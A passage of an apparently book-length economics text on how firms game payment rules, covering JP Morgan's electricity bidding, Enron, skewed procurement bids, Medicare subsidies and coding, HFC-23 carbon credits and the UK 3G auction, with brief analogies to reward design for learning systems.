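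CAISO later estimated the overpayments at about $16.7 million for the first sixteen months and $35.3 million for the next eight. The formula was already overpaying by about $1 million a month before Strategy A began, and by more than $4 million a month afterward. The auditors had compared the formula with its stated purpose. To find this flaw, they would have had to search for the bids that made the formula pay most, as JP Morgan's traders did.

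When CAISO asked to reclaim the money, JP Morgan objected that firms had relied on the published manual. The commission sided with CAISO. It reasoned that a formula's stated purpose does not override its actual results, and that every plant would still recover its full bid costs.

### Twelve strategies and five rule changes

California's grid operator, CAISO, asked for the first rule change in March 2011. By then JP Morgan's traders were also using other strategies, and they soon added more. FERC counts twelve in all, ten of which the traders began while FERC staff were investigating them. CAISO and the Midwest's grid operator together asked for five expedited rule changes. FERC approved all five and backdated them, usually to the day of the request, so that nobody could profit from the flaw while a request was pending.

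Most of the later strategies exploited physical limits built into the operators' software. A power plant cannot stop instantly. From April to June 2011, JP Morgan bid −$30 for the last hours of a day. Once it had won those hours, it bid $999 for midnight to 2 a.m. the next day. The software handled one day at a time, so the second day's price could not affect whether it accepted the first day's bid. It then had to keep the plant running while it slowed down, and the operator paid $999 for power worth about $12. JP Morgan collected about $26 million in make-whole payments in California during those eleven weeks.

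Another strategy involved the services that keep the grid stable, which a plant can provide only when it runs well above its minimum output. JP Morgan offered these services for $1 and won. It then bid $999 for energy in the real-time market, so the software turned the plants down to their minimum. Human dispatchers had to order the plants back up at the $999 bid price.

In the Midwest, the traders waited until a plant had won the last four hours of a day, then changed its stated minimum running time from four hours to twenty. The change would have brought in about $2.5 million for $123,000 worth of gas, but a grid operator employee intervened manually. JP Morgan's own compliance staff had written the day before that the twenty-hour figure did not fit the equipment and violated the tariff. This strategy relied on a false statement about the plant, so it was closer to fraud than to exploiting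 a loophole.

JP Morgan went back to bidding its costs in July 2011, but the same traders began using four more strategies in March 2012. One was for plants that had to run for at least 24 hours once started. The traders bid −$30 for the last three hours of a day, and the operator then had to pay twice the plant's cost for 21 hours of the next day. This worked much like the midnight bids of 2011, but used the minimum running time instead of the slowdown. As with the coded bids in American spectrum auctions, each fix blocked one strategy but left the incentive in place. The operators still paid a plant its own bid whenever they had to run it.

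A broader rule already in the tariff worked better. When CAISO needed particular plants to keep the grid reliable, it could pay them the market price instead of their bids. CAISO's *ISO declares FERC-ordered settlement with JPMorgan vindication for California ratepayers* (2013) credits this rule with blocking $227 million of excess costs in 2012, almost all of them from JP Morgan's units. That figure is CAISO's estimate of its own success. Still, the rule took away the bidder's control over the price when the bidder faced no competition, so it did not depend on anyone foreseeing a particular pattern of bids.

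In July 2013 JP Morgan's energy subsidiary agreed to pay $410 million, made up of a $285 million penalty and $125 million in returned profits. It admitted the facts about its bids but neither admitted nor denied that they broke the law.

### What the market monitors saw

Grid operators have market monitoring units that search bids and payments for signs of abuse. CAISO first identified the suspicious bidding in January 2011, about four months after Strategy A began. The monitors could see each bid and payment but had to ask the firm why it had bid that way.

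JP Morgan's traders gave the monitors incomplete answers in March and April 2011. They said they wanted the operator to select their units and wanted to respond to real-time prices, but they left out make-whole payments and the factor in the formula. The monitors also asked why the traders bid −$30 instead of agreeing to accept any market price. The traders replied that accepting any price would leave their income unknowable and perhaps too low. They did not mention that it would also have disqualified them from make-whole payments, or that they had been accepting any price in two of their other strategies that winter.

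When the monitors asked for the spreadsheets the firm used to judge profitability, the firm first sent accounting reports that the traders did not use. It sent the daily estimates, which one member of the traders' group consulted occasionally, in October 2011, nearly seven months after the first request. CAISO fined the firm $486,000 for the delay, roughly what one Huntington Beach unit would earn in four days at the 22 September rate.

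The monitors spotted the pattern without the firm's help, and their evidence led to the rule changes and the investigation. But they found each strategy only after it had begun to make money. The Midwest operator did better in one case because its system withheld make-whole payments while a plant was changing speed. JP Morgan tried alternating high and low bids there for one day and lost $139,000.

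### Enron and the California crisis

A decade earlier, CAISO had paid for congestion relief that never happened. When firms planned to send more power along a line than it could carry, CAISO paid others to schedule power in the opposite direction, which makes room. Traders at the energy company Enron found ways to collect these payments without relieving any congestion.

In the simplest version, Enron scheduled an export against the congested flow, collected the payment and cancelled the export after the last scheduling market closed. CAISO's *Analysis of Trading and Scheduling Strategies Described in Enron Memos* (2002) found that Enron made $54,000 this way on three days in June and July 2000. CAISO banned the practice the day after the last of these and found no further cases.

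Enron's Death Star scheme was harder to stop. Enron scheduled power through California against the congestion, then back to its starting point over lines outside the state. Kleit (2017) points out in *Market Manipulation in California's Electricity Markets* that sending electricity around a closed loop is the same as sending none. CAISO paid for scheduled flow as a proxy for actual flow. It found about $484,000 in payments to Enron that matched the Death Star routes. Across all firms, payments that might have come from loops of any kind totalled $14.4 million between 1998 and 2002. Some of these payments may have been for genuine deliveries, because CAISO often lacked the records to distinguish them from loops.

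These sums are small compared with the scale of the California electricity crisis, which made them famous. Average wholesale power costs in the state rose from about $32 per megawatt-hour in April 2000 to about $264 in December, and parts of the state had blackouts. Spence (2021), in *Regulating Competition, Both the Forest and the Trees*, writes that traders took billions of dollars from Californians using techniques mostly devised by Enron. Kleit, who once consulted for Enron, thinks its role has been greatly exaggerated.

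CAISO's figures support Kleit on the congestion schemes. Enron owned 62 percent of the rights to congestion payments on a major north–south route and earned about $34 million from them. Only about 2 percent of that came in hours when Enron's own schedules could have caused the congestion. CAISO also estimated that Enron might have raised these payments by no more than about $3.2 million by overstating demand in the south.

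Much of the damage had other causes. FERC's 2003 staff report *Price Manipulation in Western Markets* names a supply shortage and a "fatally flawed market design" as the root causes. The state had fixed household prices, so households had no reason to use less power as wholesale prices rose. The three large utilities had to buy nearly all their power at short notice and could not protect themselves with long-term contracts. The same design had worked well for two years and saved customers billions of dollars, but cheap hydropower was plentiful then, so those results were poor evidence that the design was sound.

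Five large trading companies admitted that their employees had given false natural gas prices to trade publications. The publications' price indices helped determine the price of power, so the companies could influence a number that market participants treated as a measurement. Better payment rules would not have solved this without a way to check the reports.

Market power was another cause. The energy company Reliant bought and sold so much gas at one trading point that the staff estimated it raised the December 2000 price there by $8.54 per million British thermal units. Its licence to sell gas did not prohibit this. The staff also concluded that some electricity sellers had inflated their bids. Such behaviour is profitable only if a firm is large enough to move the price, or if a shortage is so severe that even a modest seller can move it.

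### A general ban on manipulation

From 1998 California's tariff prohibited "taking unfair advantage of market rules", and the commission's staff relied on that clause when they pursued the trading firms. In 2005 Congress gave the commission broader powers, modelled on the law against securities fraud. The commission's Anti-Manipulation Rule now forbids any practice that operates as a fraud, if the firm acts with the required state of mind and in connection with a wholesale energy sale.

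This rule was not straightforward to apply to JP Morgan. *FERC Approves Enforcement Settlement Regarding California Bidding Practices*, a commentary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, observes that the bids appeared consistent with the tariff and that the payment formulas were entirely objective. The commission's enforcement staff called the bids fraudulent because they "falsely appeared economic" to the software. JP Morgan expected to lose money at market prices and sought payments intended for plants that bid in good faith.

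The disagreement is about what a bid is. If a bid is a statement of the terms on which a firm is willing to run a plant, JP Morgan's bids were misleading even though every number was within the limits. If a bid is only a move in a game with published rules, Strategy A was purely a loophole, which JP Morgan exploited alone and without lying.

The argument for a general ban is that nobody can foresee every abuse or, in the commission's words, that "no list of prohibited activities could be all-inclusive". A regulator that can enforce only specific rules cannot punish a new abuse until it has written a rule against it. Spence adds that American law has long let agencies enforce a broad standard case by case, even against firms that complied with the detailed rules. JP Morgan's conduct supports the argument for a general ban, since it continued through four rule changes. It is less clear whether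 the general ban stopped it, because the last strategies ended in November 2012, a month after the commission had approved a fifth rule change and ordered a second investigation.

Critics object that firms cannot know in advance what a general ban forbids. Their best example is the case against a fund called Powhatan. PJM, a grid operator in the mid-Atlantic and Midwestern states, charged its customers more for energy lost in transmission than the losses cost. It refunded part of the surplus to traders according to the volume they traded. Houlian Chen, who traded for Powhatan, placed pairs of trades that cancelled each other out and collected the refunds. The commission had warned in an earlier ruling that such refunds could lead traders to trade just to collect them, but it approved them anyway. It later imposed a $30 million fine, and by early 2021 no court had ruled on the merits.

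Hogan argues that competitive markets depend on firms pursuing profit, and that a firm often cannot tell a flaw in the market rules from a deliberate feature. Wind farms in the United States received a tax credit for each unit of electricity they generated, so they would offer to pay the grid to take their power. Those bids were negative, like JP Morgan's, and Hogan does not consider them manipulation. Powhatan paid for part of Hogan's paper, and he lists JP Morgan's energy subsidiary among his past and present clients, but these ties don't affect whether the wind example is sound.

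The commission's treatment of the Californian utilities strengthens the objection. In 2000 the utilities understated their demand in the day-ahead market to push prices down. The commission found that this broke the anti-gaming clause but ordered no repayment, because the utilities had reduced their costs and so had no profits to return. Other firms overstated their demand, often with CAISO's encouragement, because this offset the utilities' understatement. Kleit notes that a word like "unfair" leaves much to the judgement of whoever applies it.

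The objection is much weaker in JP Morgan's case. Powhatan's trader stopped when PJM's market monitor complained, and the incentive he used was public knowledge. JP Morgan's traders kept devising new strategies after the monitors had questioned them and the commission had closed off earlier ones. By 2012 they could hardly have thought that the operators intended these payments.

Hogan proposes a compromise in which a firm that finds a possible flaw must report it, perhaps in confidence. After a short wait, the firm could use the flaw until the operator changed the rule. This would give firms a reason to report flaws, though the operator might still have to pay for those it was slow to fix. A developer doesn't owe a learner fair notice, but adding a general standard to a reward function would still require a person or another system to apply it consistently.

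### Gaming that leaves no file

Economists who study spectrum auctions usually have to infer a bidder's purpose from its bids. In JP Morgan's case, investigators had much stronger evidence of intent: the traders' profit forecast, a presentation that credited a new strategy with capturing make-whole revenue, and the warning from compliance staff. However, the published facts come from a negotiated settlement, and no court tested the conclusion that the firm had committed fraud. Hogan complains that confidential settlements also make it hard for outsiders to examine the faulty rules.

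Enforcement files are a poor guide to how common gaming is, because they cover only the firms that regulators caught. JP Morgan was conspicuous because units that had rarely run were suddenly collecting millions of dollars a month from bids at the very edge of what the rules allowed. A firm that shaded its bids slightly, in a few hours a week, might never attract a monitor's attention. The flawed Californian formula overpaid generators by $52 million, of which about $35 million went to JP Morgan. The other $17 million went to other generators, and the published orders do not establish whether any of them had bid to get it.

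## Statistical studies: procurement contracts and regulatory formulas

Gaming that regulators never hear about can still leave traces in ordinary records. Road agencies keep every bid on a contract, including the losing ones, and many also record how much asphalt or concrete the job finally took. Economists can use these records to estimate how common gaming is and what it costs, and to simulate what the same firms would have done under another rule. Case reports rarely allow either. Gaming is hard to distinguish from honest behaviour, though, because a contractor may charge a high price to exploit the rule or because the work is expensive.

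### How skewed bidding works

American states buy much of their road and bridge work through unit-price contracts. The agency's engineers list the items a job needs and estimate the quantity of each. Each contractor bids a price per unit for every item. The agency multiplies each price by the estimated quantity and adds up the results. The contractor with the lowest total, called the score, wins. The agency then pays the winner's unit prices for the quantities actually used.

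Suppose a job has two items. The agency expects to use 100 units of each, and a unit of either costs the contractor 10. One contractor has studied the site and expects 150 units of the first item and 50 of the second. The work will cost 2,000 however the 200 units are split, but the payment depends on the price set for each item.

| Prices bid | Score | Payment for 150 and 50 units | Payment for 100 and 100 | Payment for 50 and 150 |
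|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 10 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| 19 and 1 | 2,000 | 2,900 | 2,000 | 1,100 |
| 13 and 1 | 1,400 | 2,000 | 1,400 | 800 |

Prices of 19 and 1 look no more expensive to the agency than prices of 10 and 10, but they earn the contractor 900 if its forecast is right. Economists call this skewed bidding, and the construction industry calls it unbalanced bidding. It is a loophole in the narrow sense, like free default in Australia's licence auction.

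The bottom row shows why skewing may cost the agency less than it seems to. If several contractors make the same forecast, they will compete until the score is near 1,400, and the agency will pay about what the work costs. If only one contractor makes that forecast, it can bid just under 2,000 and keep most of the 900. It can also beat a rival that would have done the work more cheaply. A contractor that bids 19 and 1 loses 900 if its forecast is backwards, as the last column shows.

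### Timber sales and the runner-up's bid

Timber auctions provide some of the clearest evidence that bidders skew their bids deliberately. Athey and Levin (2001), in *Information and Competition in U.S. Forest Service Timber Auctions*, studied sales in which the Forest Service estimated how much of each tree species stood on a tract, and firms bid a price per unit for each species. The firm with the highest total bid, calculated from the agency's estimates, won and paid its bid prices for the timber it actually cut. A firm could therefore profit by bidding high on species the agency had overestimated and low on those it had underestimated. For example, suppose the agency expects equal amounts of Douglas fir and western hemlock, but a firm expects 60 percent fir. If the firm bids $50 for fir and $150 for hemlock, its bid averages $100 per unit under the agency's estimate, but it expects to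 pay an average of $90.

Athey and Levin compared the bids in 697 ascending auctions in Oregon and Washington with the timber that the winners later cut. In 480 of these sales, the agency's estimate of the species mix was wrong by more than 2.5 percentage points. Winners had clearly skewed their bids in the profitable direction in 233 of them and in the wrong direction in 138. In the other 217 sales, the estimate was nearly right and there was little to exploit, and winners clearly skewed the profitable way in 87 and the wrong way in 82. The winners seem to have known something about the trees that the agency did not, but their knowledge was far from perfect, since they skewed the right way only 58 percent of the time across all the sales.

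Competition returned most of the gain to the government. An error of five percentage points in the agency's estimate widened the gap between what the winner bid and what it paid by about $4 per thousand board feet of timber, but it also raised the winning bid by about $3.22. The agency lost the remaining $0.76, compared with an average winning bid of $125, and this loss was not statistically distinguishable from zero. An earlier version of the study used a more elaborate model and estimated a loss of similar size that was statistically distinguishable from zero.

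Policymakers had worried about a different figure, the 17 percent of sales in which a losing bid would have brought in more money than the winning one, given the timber actually cut. Those differences add up to a loss of 1.7 percent of revenue. Athey and Levin doubt that the government could have captured this money, because firms would have bid differently under any other rule. The same objection applies to most estimates that hold behaviour fixed while changing the rule.

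Loggers may have wasted some timber, but that alone cannot explain the pattern. A firm that had bid high on fir could make its forecast come true by destroying low-grade fir logs instead of paying for them. But the runner-up, which never cut a tree on the tract, had skewed its bids in the right direction as often as the winner. Destroying logs would also have reduced the total volume, and errors in the species mix had almost no correlation with shortfalls in that volume.

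Unbalanced bidding is much harder to detect without final quantities. *Evaluation of Unbalanced Bidding on Highway Projects* (Shrestha and Paliwal, 2026) compared winning prices on 52 Texas resurfacing jobs with the engineers' cost estimates to look for front-loading, in which a contractor inflates the price of early work to get paid sooner. Prices for traffic control, the earliest item, averaged 68 percent above the estimate. Prices for pavement repair were below the estimate, but those for two later items were slightly above it, and the study concludes that the evidence does not prove systematic unbalancing. Even if markups had fallen steadily from the earliest item to the last, the result would have been ambiguous, because engineers may underestimate what traffic control costs.

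### California's safeguards

Skewing bids can also cost much less than changing a contract. Bajari, Houghton and Tadelis (2014), in *Bidding for Incomplete Contracts*, examined highway paving in California. If contractors expect a job to bring an extra dollar of pure profit later on, competition should lead them to bid a dollar less. In the 2007 draft of the paper, bids instead rose by about two dollars for every extra dollar that the state would pay for some kinds of change, even after adjustment for differences in construction costs. Contractors evidently expected these changes to cost them more than they brought in, through disrupted schedules, haggling and disputes. In the published paper, they estimate such adaptation costs at 7.5 to 14 percent of the winning bid. The gain from skewing is modest by comparison in the draft.

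California's rules may explain why bids were only modestly unbalanced. The state can reject a highly unbalanced bid, and people in the industry say this is most likely why the lowest bidder lost 4 percent of the contracts. Either side can also reopen the price of an item if its quantity differs from the estimate by 25 percent or more. In the invented example, the first item overran by 50 percent, so the state could have challenged the price of 19.

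Florida's threshold for reopening a price is 125 percent. Luo and Takahashi (2019), in *Bidding for Contracts under Uncertain Demand*, found that skewing there mattered economically, and they attribute the disagreement with the Californian study to this difference in the rules. If they are right, the Californian estimate measures the skewing that remained with the safeguards in place, and is not evidence that the safeguards were unnecessary.

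### Skewing as insurance

An agency could end skewing by using lump-sum, or fixed-price, contracts, in which each contractor bids one total price. Without unit prices, a contractor has nothing to skew and cannot profit from an overrun. Bolotnyy and Vasserman (2023), in *Scaling Auctions as Insurance*, argue that for bridge maintenance in Massachusetts, switching to lump-sum contracts would cost far more than skewing does.

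They first explain why a contractor might skew its bid even if it has found no error in the agency's estimates. Suppose, with new invented figures, that a contractor needs 400 above its direct costs to cover overheads. Every unit again costs 10. The first item will certainly take 100 units, while the second is equally likely to take 50 or 150. Pricing both items at 12 brings in either 300 or 500 above direct costs. Pricing them at 14 and 10 brings in 400 either way. Both bids have a score of 2,400 and cost the agency the same on average, but the skewed one is safer for the contractor. If skewing were banned, the contractor would have to bear the risk and would charge more for doing so.

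A lump sum would expose the contractor to much more risk. The work in this example costs either 1,500 or 2,500, so a fixed payment of 2,400 leaves the contractor with a profit of 900 or a loss of 100. Bridge repair costs are often uncertain in this way, because crews discover further damage once they open a structure. Many of the contractors are small family firms, and a single public contract is large compared with their earnings.

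The data in Bolotnyy and Vasserman's 2022 presentation cover 440 bridge projects from 1998 to 2016. A typical project had six or seven bidders and nearly 70 kinds of item. Contractors, especially the winners, bid higher on items that later overran. They also charged smaller markups on items whose quantities were hard to predict, as the insurance argument implies.

The economists then built a model in which a contractor with a given score chooses its prices to make this sum as large as possible:

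Σ [ q(b − c) − (γ/2) σ²(b − c)² ]

For each item, q is the quantity the contractor expects, b its price, c its cost and σ² the uncertainty about the quantity. γ measures how much the contractor dislikes risk. If γ is zero, the contractor does best to put the whole bid on the item whose quantity the agency has most underestimated. In the presentation's example, two bids for concrete and traffic cones each score $1,000. An extreme bid of $98 per ton of concrete and $1 per cone has an expected profit of $760, but the contractor values it at $383 after subtracting risk. A milder bid of $50 per ton and $25 per cone has a lower expected profit, $568, but the contractor values it at $495.

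Bolotnyy and Vasserman estimated bidders' costs and attitudes to risk from the real bids, then simulated bidding under other rules. Most of the results below come from their summary in Microeconomic Insights, *The case for scaling auctions when spending on infrastructure*, and the minimum-price result is from the 2022 presentation.

| Simulated change | Effect on the state's spending, median project |
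|---|---|
| Lump-sum contract | +42% |
| Lump-sum contract, with the same firms bidding as before | +96% |
| Lump-sum contract that the parties can renegotiate | +8.5% to +14%, depending on bargaining power |
| Contractors know the final quantities in advance | nearly +2% |
| Minimum price for each item, at 25% of the market rate | −3.2% |

The difference between 42 and 96 percent arises because lump-sum contracts would drive away firms with high costs or a strong dislike of risk, and the firms that stayed would be more competitive. Knowing the final quantities would remove the contractors' risk, which by itself would save the state 14.5 percent. But it would also prevent forecasting mistakes that had been saving the state money.

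### How well the insurance argument holds up

None of the bridge projects used a lump-sum contract, so the 42 percent is a prediction from the model. It depends heavily on how much contractors dislike risk, which is estimated from their reluctance to submit extreme bids. Bajari and colleagues attribute similar reluctance in California mainly to fear that officials would reject the bid. If Massachusetts contractors had the same fear, the model would overestimate their dislike of risk and therefore the cost of a lump-sum contract.

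The evidence from Massachusetts mostly favours the insurance explanation. The state had never imposed a significant penalty for near-zero prices, so contractors had little reason to expect rejection. Fear of rejection also would not obviously lead them to charge smaller markups on uncertain items. The exact extra cost of a lump sum is less certain. The 2022 presentation put it at 86.8 percent, about twice the published estimate and close to the published result for an unchanged set of bidders.

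Contractors might also cause the overruns they profit from, by using more of the items they had priced high. State managers have to approve changes on site, but Bolotnyy and Vasserman tested the worst case, in which contractors had deliberately caused every profitable overrun in the data. This assumption cut the extra cost of a lump-sum contract by only about 30 percent, so the lump sum was still more expensive. However, the simulations count payments to contractors and not the state's administrative costs. An engineer at Florida's transportation department told Luo and Takahashi that tracking materials accounts for most of the administrative cost of unit-price contracts.

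Florida uses both fixed-price and unit-price contracts, which allows a comparison of the two. Managers tend to use unit prices for riskier jobs, so a simple comparison, which shows no significant difference in how firms bid, is misleading. Luo and Takahashi corrected for this using data on how busy each office was. Unit-price contracts take more staff time, so busy offices use more fixed-price contracts for reasons that have little to do with a job's risk. With this correction, they found signs that fixed-price bids include a charge for risk.

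They then simulated switching Florida's existing unit-price contracts to fixed prices, which raised the expected payment by 2.8 to 6.9 percent. The Massachusetts estimate was also an increase, but a far larger one. Capping the prices that contractors used for skewing saved less than 0.2 percent. Luo and Takahashi's published version (2025) concludes that the agency should bear the risk when it is large and the contractor should bear it when it is small. Two independent studies therefore indicate that abolishing unit prices would probably cost more than it saved on uncertain projects, but neither supports unit prices for every job.

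Hernández-Chanto and Rivera Mora (2024), in *Optimal Scaling Auctions*, reach a similar conclusion from theory. In their model, skewing appears even when the agency and the contractors have identical information, and they argue that agencies should allow it. They also study a hybrid contract, in which a contractor may ask for an upfront payment as well as a price for each item, and find that it is cheaper for the agency than either a lump sum or unit prices alone. In the overheads example, the contractor could ask for 400 upfront and bid 10 for each item, which removes its risk without skewing.

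The insurance argument assumes that participants are risk-averse. A learner trained to raise its average reward is not risk-averse unless the designer makes it so. It would gain nothing from insurance, and risk would not deter it from the extreme bids that contractors avoid. A reward designer can still use the method of comparing a proposed patch with the flawed rule it replaces, allowing for how behaviour will change under each.

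### Drug subsidies tied to insurers' own premiums

A road agency writes its own quantity estimates, but other payment formulas use figures from the firms being paid. Medicare, the American public insurance scheme for older and disabled people, covers prescription drugs through private insurers under Part D. For members on low incomes, Medicare pays the premium up to a benchmark, which is a weighted average of premiums in the region. It also assigns many of these members to plans priced at or below the benchmark.

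Decarolis (2015), in *Medicare Part D*, studied whether insurers exploit the subsidy. In a companion article the same year, Decarolis traced the problem to how the two rules combine. Suppose an insurer owns plans A and B, A has 40 percent of the weight in the regional average, and all other premiums are 30. If the insurer raises A's premium from 30 to 50, the benchmark rises to 38. Plan A then costs too much to receive assigned members, but B can charge 38 and still qualify, so it can take in members who leave A. Medicare pays 38 for people it used to cover for 30. As with Turkey's mobile licences, a firm's price in one place changes what it can earn in another. The exploit works best for an insurer large enough to move the average, so it also involves market power.

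Decarolis used an index of market concentration to measure how easily insurers could manipulate the subsidy, and tested whether premiums grew faster where the index had risen. Because premiums can also affect concentration, the study used instrumental variables, a technique that relies only on variation in the index that comes from an outside source. Changes in the index could explain a large share of the growth in premiums between 2006 and 2011. In a 2013 draft, Decarolis found the effect especially in the part of the premium that Medicare pays directly.

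Some insurers may instead have raised premiums to avoid losing money on low-income members. John Hsu and colleagues, whose abstract appears in PNHP's *Private insurers game Part D* (2010), found that Medicare paid too little to cover the drugs these members used. An insurer could avoid the loss by pricing its plans above the benchmark. Under either explanation, a plan would raise its premium and lose its low-income members, but only an insurer gaming the subsidy would want its other plan to pick them up.

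The remedies differ too. If insurers are manipulating the benchmark, Medicare could leave each insurer's own premiums out of the benchmark that applies to its plans. An insurer's premiums would then not affect its own benchmark, just as the winner's bid in a second-price auction does not set the price it pays. If insurers are avoiding losses, Medicare needs to pay more accurately for people who need more medicine, and changing the benchmark would not help.

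Decarolis reached a more favourable verdict on Part D in a later study with Polyakova and Ryan. *Subsidy Design in Privately-Provided Social Insurance* (2015) found that the program gives insurers relatively little incentive to raise the subsidy and performs nearly as well as the best possible fixed voucher. The findings may be compatible, because a subsidy can work well across the program as a whole and still be exploited by a few large insurers in particular regions.

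### Payments for recorded diagnoses

Medicare also pays private insurers to provide members' general health care, through its Medicare Advantage program. It pays more for sicker members so that insurers will not turn them away. The formula multiplies a base payment by a risk score, which depends on age, sex and the diagnoses on the member's record. An insurer can therefore raise its income by having doctors record more diagnoses, without treating anyone differently. In traditional Medicare, where the government pays doctors directly, most payments don't depend on diagnoses.

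In *Upcoding* (2020), Geruso and Layton studied how the average score of everyone in a local market changed as private plans' market share changed. Comparing private plan members' scores with everyone else's would prove little, because the plans may attract different people. If people move from traditional Medicare to private plans and their recorded health stays the same, the market average doesn't change, however healthy or sick they are. But if everyone's score is 1.0 in traditional Medicare and 1.1 in a private plan, the average rises from 1.02 to 1.05 when private plans grow from 20 to 50 percent of the market. From such changes, they estimated that private plans produce scores 6 to 16 percent higher than the same people would have in traditional Medicare.

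Some of these extra diagnoses are probably real illnesses that doctors in traditional Medicare had no financial reason to record, and the study cannot separate them from exaggerations. The government overpays in both cases because it set the value of each diagnosis using traditional Medicare's less complete records.

Medicare's main correction is to reduce all private plans' scores by the same percentage, 5.9 percent in recent years. This recovers money, but an insurer still gains from each diagnosis it adds, and insurers that record diagnoses sparingly take the same percentage cut as those that record them aggressively. In March 2025 the Medicare Payment Advisory Commission, which advises Congress, projected that heavier coding would add about $40 billion to that year's payments even after the reduction.

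### Carbon credits for a waste gas

A formula in the carbon market gave factories a reason to create more of the pollution it was meant to reduce, whereas insurers who record more diagnoses do not make anyone sicker. Under the Clean Development Mechanism, part of the Kyoto climate treaty, projects in developing countries earned a tradable credit for each tonne of carbon dioxide, or the equivalent in other gases, that they kept out of the air. The rules counted a tonne of HFC-23, a by-product of making the refrigerant HCFC-22, as 11,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide.

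A factory whose waste gas amounts to 3 percent of its refrigerant output earns 351 credits per tonne of refrigerant, worth €3,510 at an illustrative €10 per credit. Michael Wara calculated in *Is the Global Carbon Market Working?* (2007) that factories could earn almost twice as much from the credits as from selling the refrigerant. Wara valued the credits through 2012 at about €4.7 billion, for gas that would have cost less than €100 million to destroy.

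The designers had foreseen part of the danger, so they admitted only factories with a production history and limited both the output and the proportion of waste gas that could earn credits. In a 2011 study of the factories' monitoring reports, Lambert Schneider found that some produced less waste gas per tonne of refrigerant in periods when they could not claim credits for it. Comparing a factory with itself rules out many innocent explanations, such as older equipment, but not every change in how the factory was running.

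Russian projects, which operated under a different part of the treaty, provide stronger evidence. In 2015 Schneider and Anja Kollmuss reported on every Russian project that destroyed HFC-23 or another potent gas, SF6. All of these projects increased their waste gas to unprecedented levels once they could earn credits for the increase.

Regulators responded in 2011 by cutting the proportion of waste gas that could earn Clean Development Mechanism credits to 1 percent. The European Union, the main buyer, stopped accepting HFC-23 credits in 2013. Ending the payments also removed a reason to destroy the gas. Atmospheric measurements by Stanley and colleagues (2020) showed that global HFC-23 emissions reached a record high in 2018, although China and India had reported destroying nearly all of theirs. Wara had proposed paying factories only what it cost them to capture and destroy the gas, which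 would have been cheaper and given them nothing to gain by producing more of it.

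## Laboratory experiments and simulations of rules before use

Governments often learn how firms will respond to a rule by paying them under it. A designer can test a draft rule more cheaply on volunteers who act as bidders and earn money for it, or on a computer model of the bidders. Britain did both before its sale of 3G licences in 2000. Economists' work on the sale, mostly experiments and simulations, cost about £100,000, and the sale raised £22.5 billion.

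### Test bidders who needed better pay

Britain first planned to sell four licences through a hybrid of open and sealed bidding. Binmore and Klemperer, who helped design it, write in *The Biggest Auction Ever* (2002) that the four winners would then bid openly again in a third stage to settle who got which licence. Because the design was so complicated, the team tested it on volunteers, who each received a flat fee plus a share of the profit they made for the company they represented.

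In the first pilots, the design looked hopelessly inefficient because it failed to place the licences with the companies that valued them most. The team then doubled the volunteers' profit share, so that they earned £50 each on average. After that, the winners' combined valuations were always within 2 or 3 percent of the highest possible total.

That measure is lenient. Suppose five companies compete for four licences and value a licence at 10, 9, 8, 7 and 6.5. If the fifth company wins in place of the fourth, the total value falls by only 1.5 percent, from 34 to 33.5, even though the wrong company has a licence. The team also ranked every possible allocation from best to worst. The volunteers usually reached the best one, sometimes the second best, and only occasionally a worse one.

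Binmore and Klemperer credit the higher pay, though the team may also have fixed other early problems between sessions. If they are right, the team nearly rejected a workable design because poorly paid volunteers didn't try hard enough. When the purpose of a test is to find loopholes, low effort causes the opposite error, because volunteers who aren't trying won't find any and the rule will look safe. This error is also harder to catch, since a designer whose first pilot goes well has much less reason to double the pay and run it again than a team whose pilots went badly.

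Officials also took the role of bidders in the experimental software. Binmore and Klemperer think this did a lot to convince the non-economists that the design would work, when equations did little to persuade them. Britain never tested the hybrid design with real bidders, because it dropped the design once it had a fifth licence to sell.

### Hostile bidders and a loophole closed on paper

The existing operators fiercely opposed the hybrid, which would have helped newcomers compete with them. One major bidder hired two Nobel laureates to look for arguments against it. A bidder also commissioned rival experiments, in which the hybrid did not necessarily attract more newcomers than an auction where all winners paid the same price. Binmore and Klemperer reply that those experiments made entry relatively easy, whereas the hybrid was designed for a market where entry was hard. Both sets of results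 could be sound, since each applies only to the market its experimenters set up.

This kind of opposition gives the designer free red-teaming by people with a lot of money at stake. But it is one-sided, because bidders attack rules that hurt them and would do better to keep quiet until the sale about any loophole that favours them.

The British team found one such loophole by reasoning about what an operator would want. Newcomers needed roaming, the right to use an existing operator's network. After two operators challenged compulsory roaming in court, one of the others was willing to offer it, but only if it won a 3G licence itself. Newcomers would therefore bid only if they could withdraw their winning bids if that operator lost. The government would then auction their licences again, so the operator could lose on purpose, wait for the newcomers to withdraw and buy a licence cheaply in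 the second sale.

The team responded by adding a step. If the operator lost, the government would ask the other existing operators whether they would now offer roaming, and the result would become final if any of them agreed. They probably would, because agreeing would shut a strong competitor out of 3G. The operator could no longer count on a second sale, so losing on purpose became too risky. Unlike most of the patches in California's electricity market, this one removed the reward for the exploit. Two operators later offered roaming voluntarily, so the government never had to use the added step.

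In late 1999 Vodafone bid for the German company Mannesmann, which had just bought Orange, another British operator. Vodafone promised to sell Orange but could not guarantee a sale before the auction, so it asked the government to let both companies bid. For a time, one owner would profit from the results of two bidders. The consequences were harder to predict by reasoning alone, so the team used calculations and computer simulations. These showed that shared ownership would have a negligible effect on who won the licences, across the range of valuations the team thought likely. The government allowed both companies to bid if they did not share information or coordinate. Binmore and Klemperer know of no evidence that this led to inefficient bidding.

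The team regards the limit on bidders' deposits as its main mistake. Deposits started at £50 million and rose to no more than £100 million, although even the cheapest licences sold for about £4 billion. A winner could have defaulted and lost only about one-fortieth of the price. The team had proposed deposits that kept rising with the bids, but it gave way when others insisted on a limit. No winner defaulted, so the weakness did no harm, but better testing would not have removed it, because the team already knew of the danger.

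### Medicare's median price

Medicare held auctions for home medical equipment in which bidders could withdraw without penalty. About a quarter of the people it covers use such equipment each year, including wheelchairs, oxygen supplies and glucose monitors. Medicare used to pay for it from an official price list. In 2009 it held auctions in nine metropolitan areas to set lower prices, and it later extended the programme to a hundred areas.

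*Can Competitive Bidding Work in Health Care?* (Ji, 2021) explains that Medicare accepted the lowest bidders until their combined capacity met expected demand, paid every winner the median of the winning bids, and let winners decline their contracts without penalty.

Suppose five suppliers can each provide one unit, at costs of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50, and Medicare needs three. If each supplier bids its cost, the three cheapest win and Medicare pays them the median winning bid, 20. The supplier whose cost is 30 would lose money at that price, so it withdraws. The remaining suppliers have even higher costs and would refuse its contract too, so Medicare gets two units instead of three. If Medicare had paid the lowest losing bid, 40, all three winners would have supplied at a profit.

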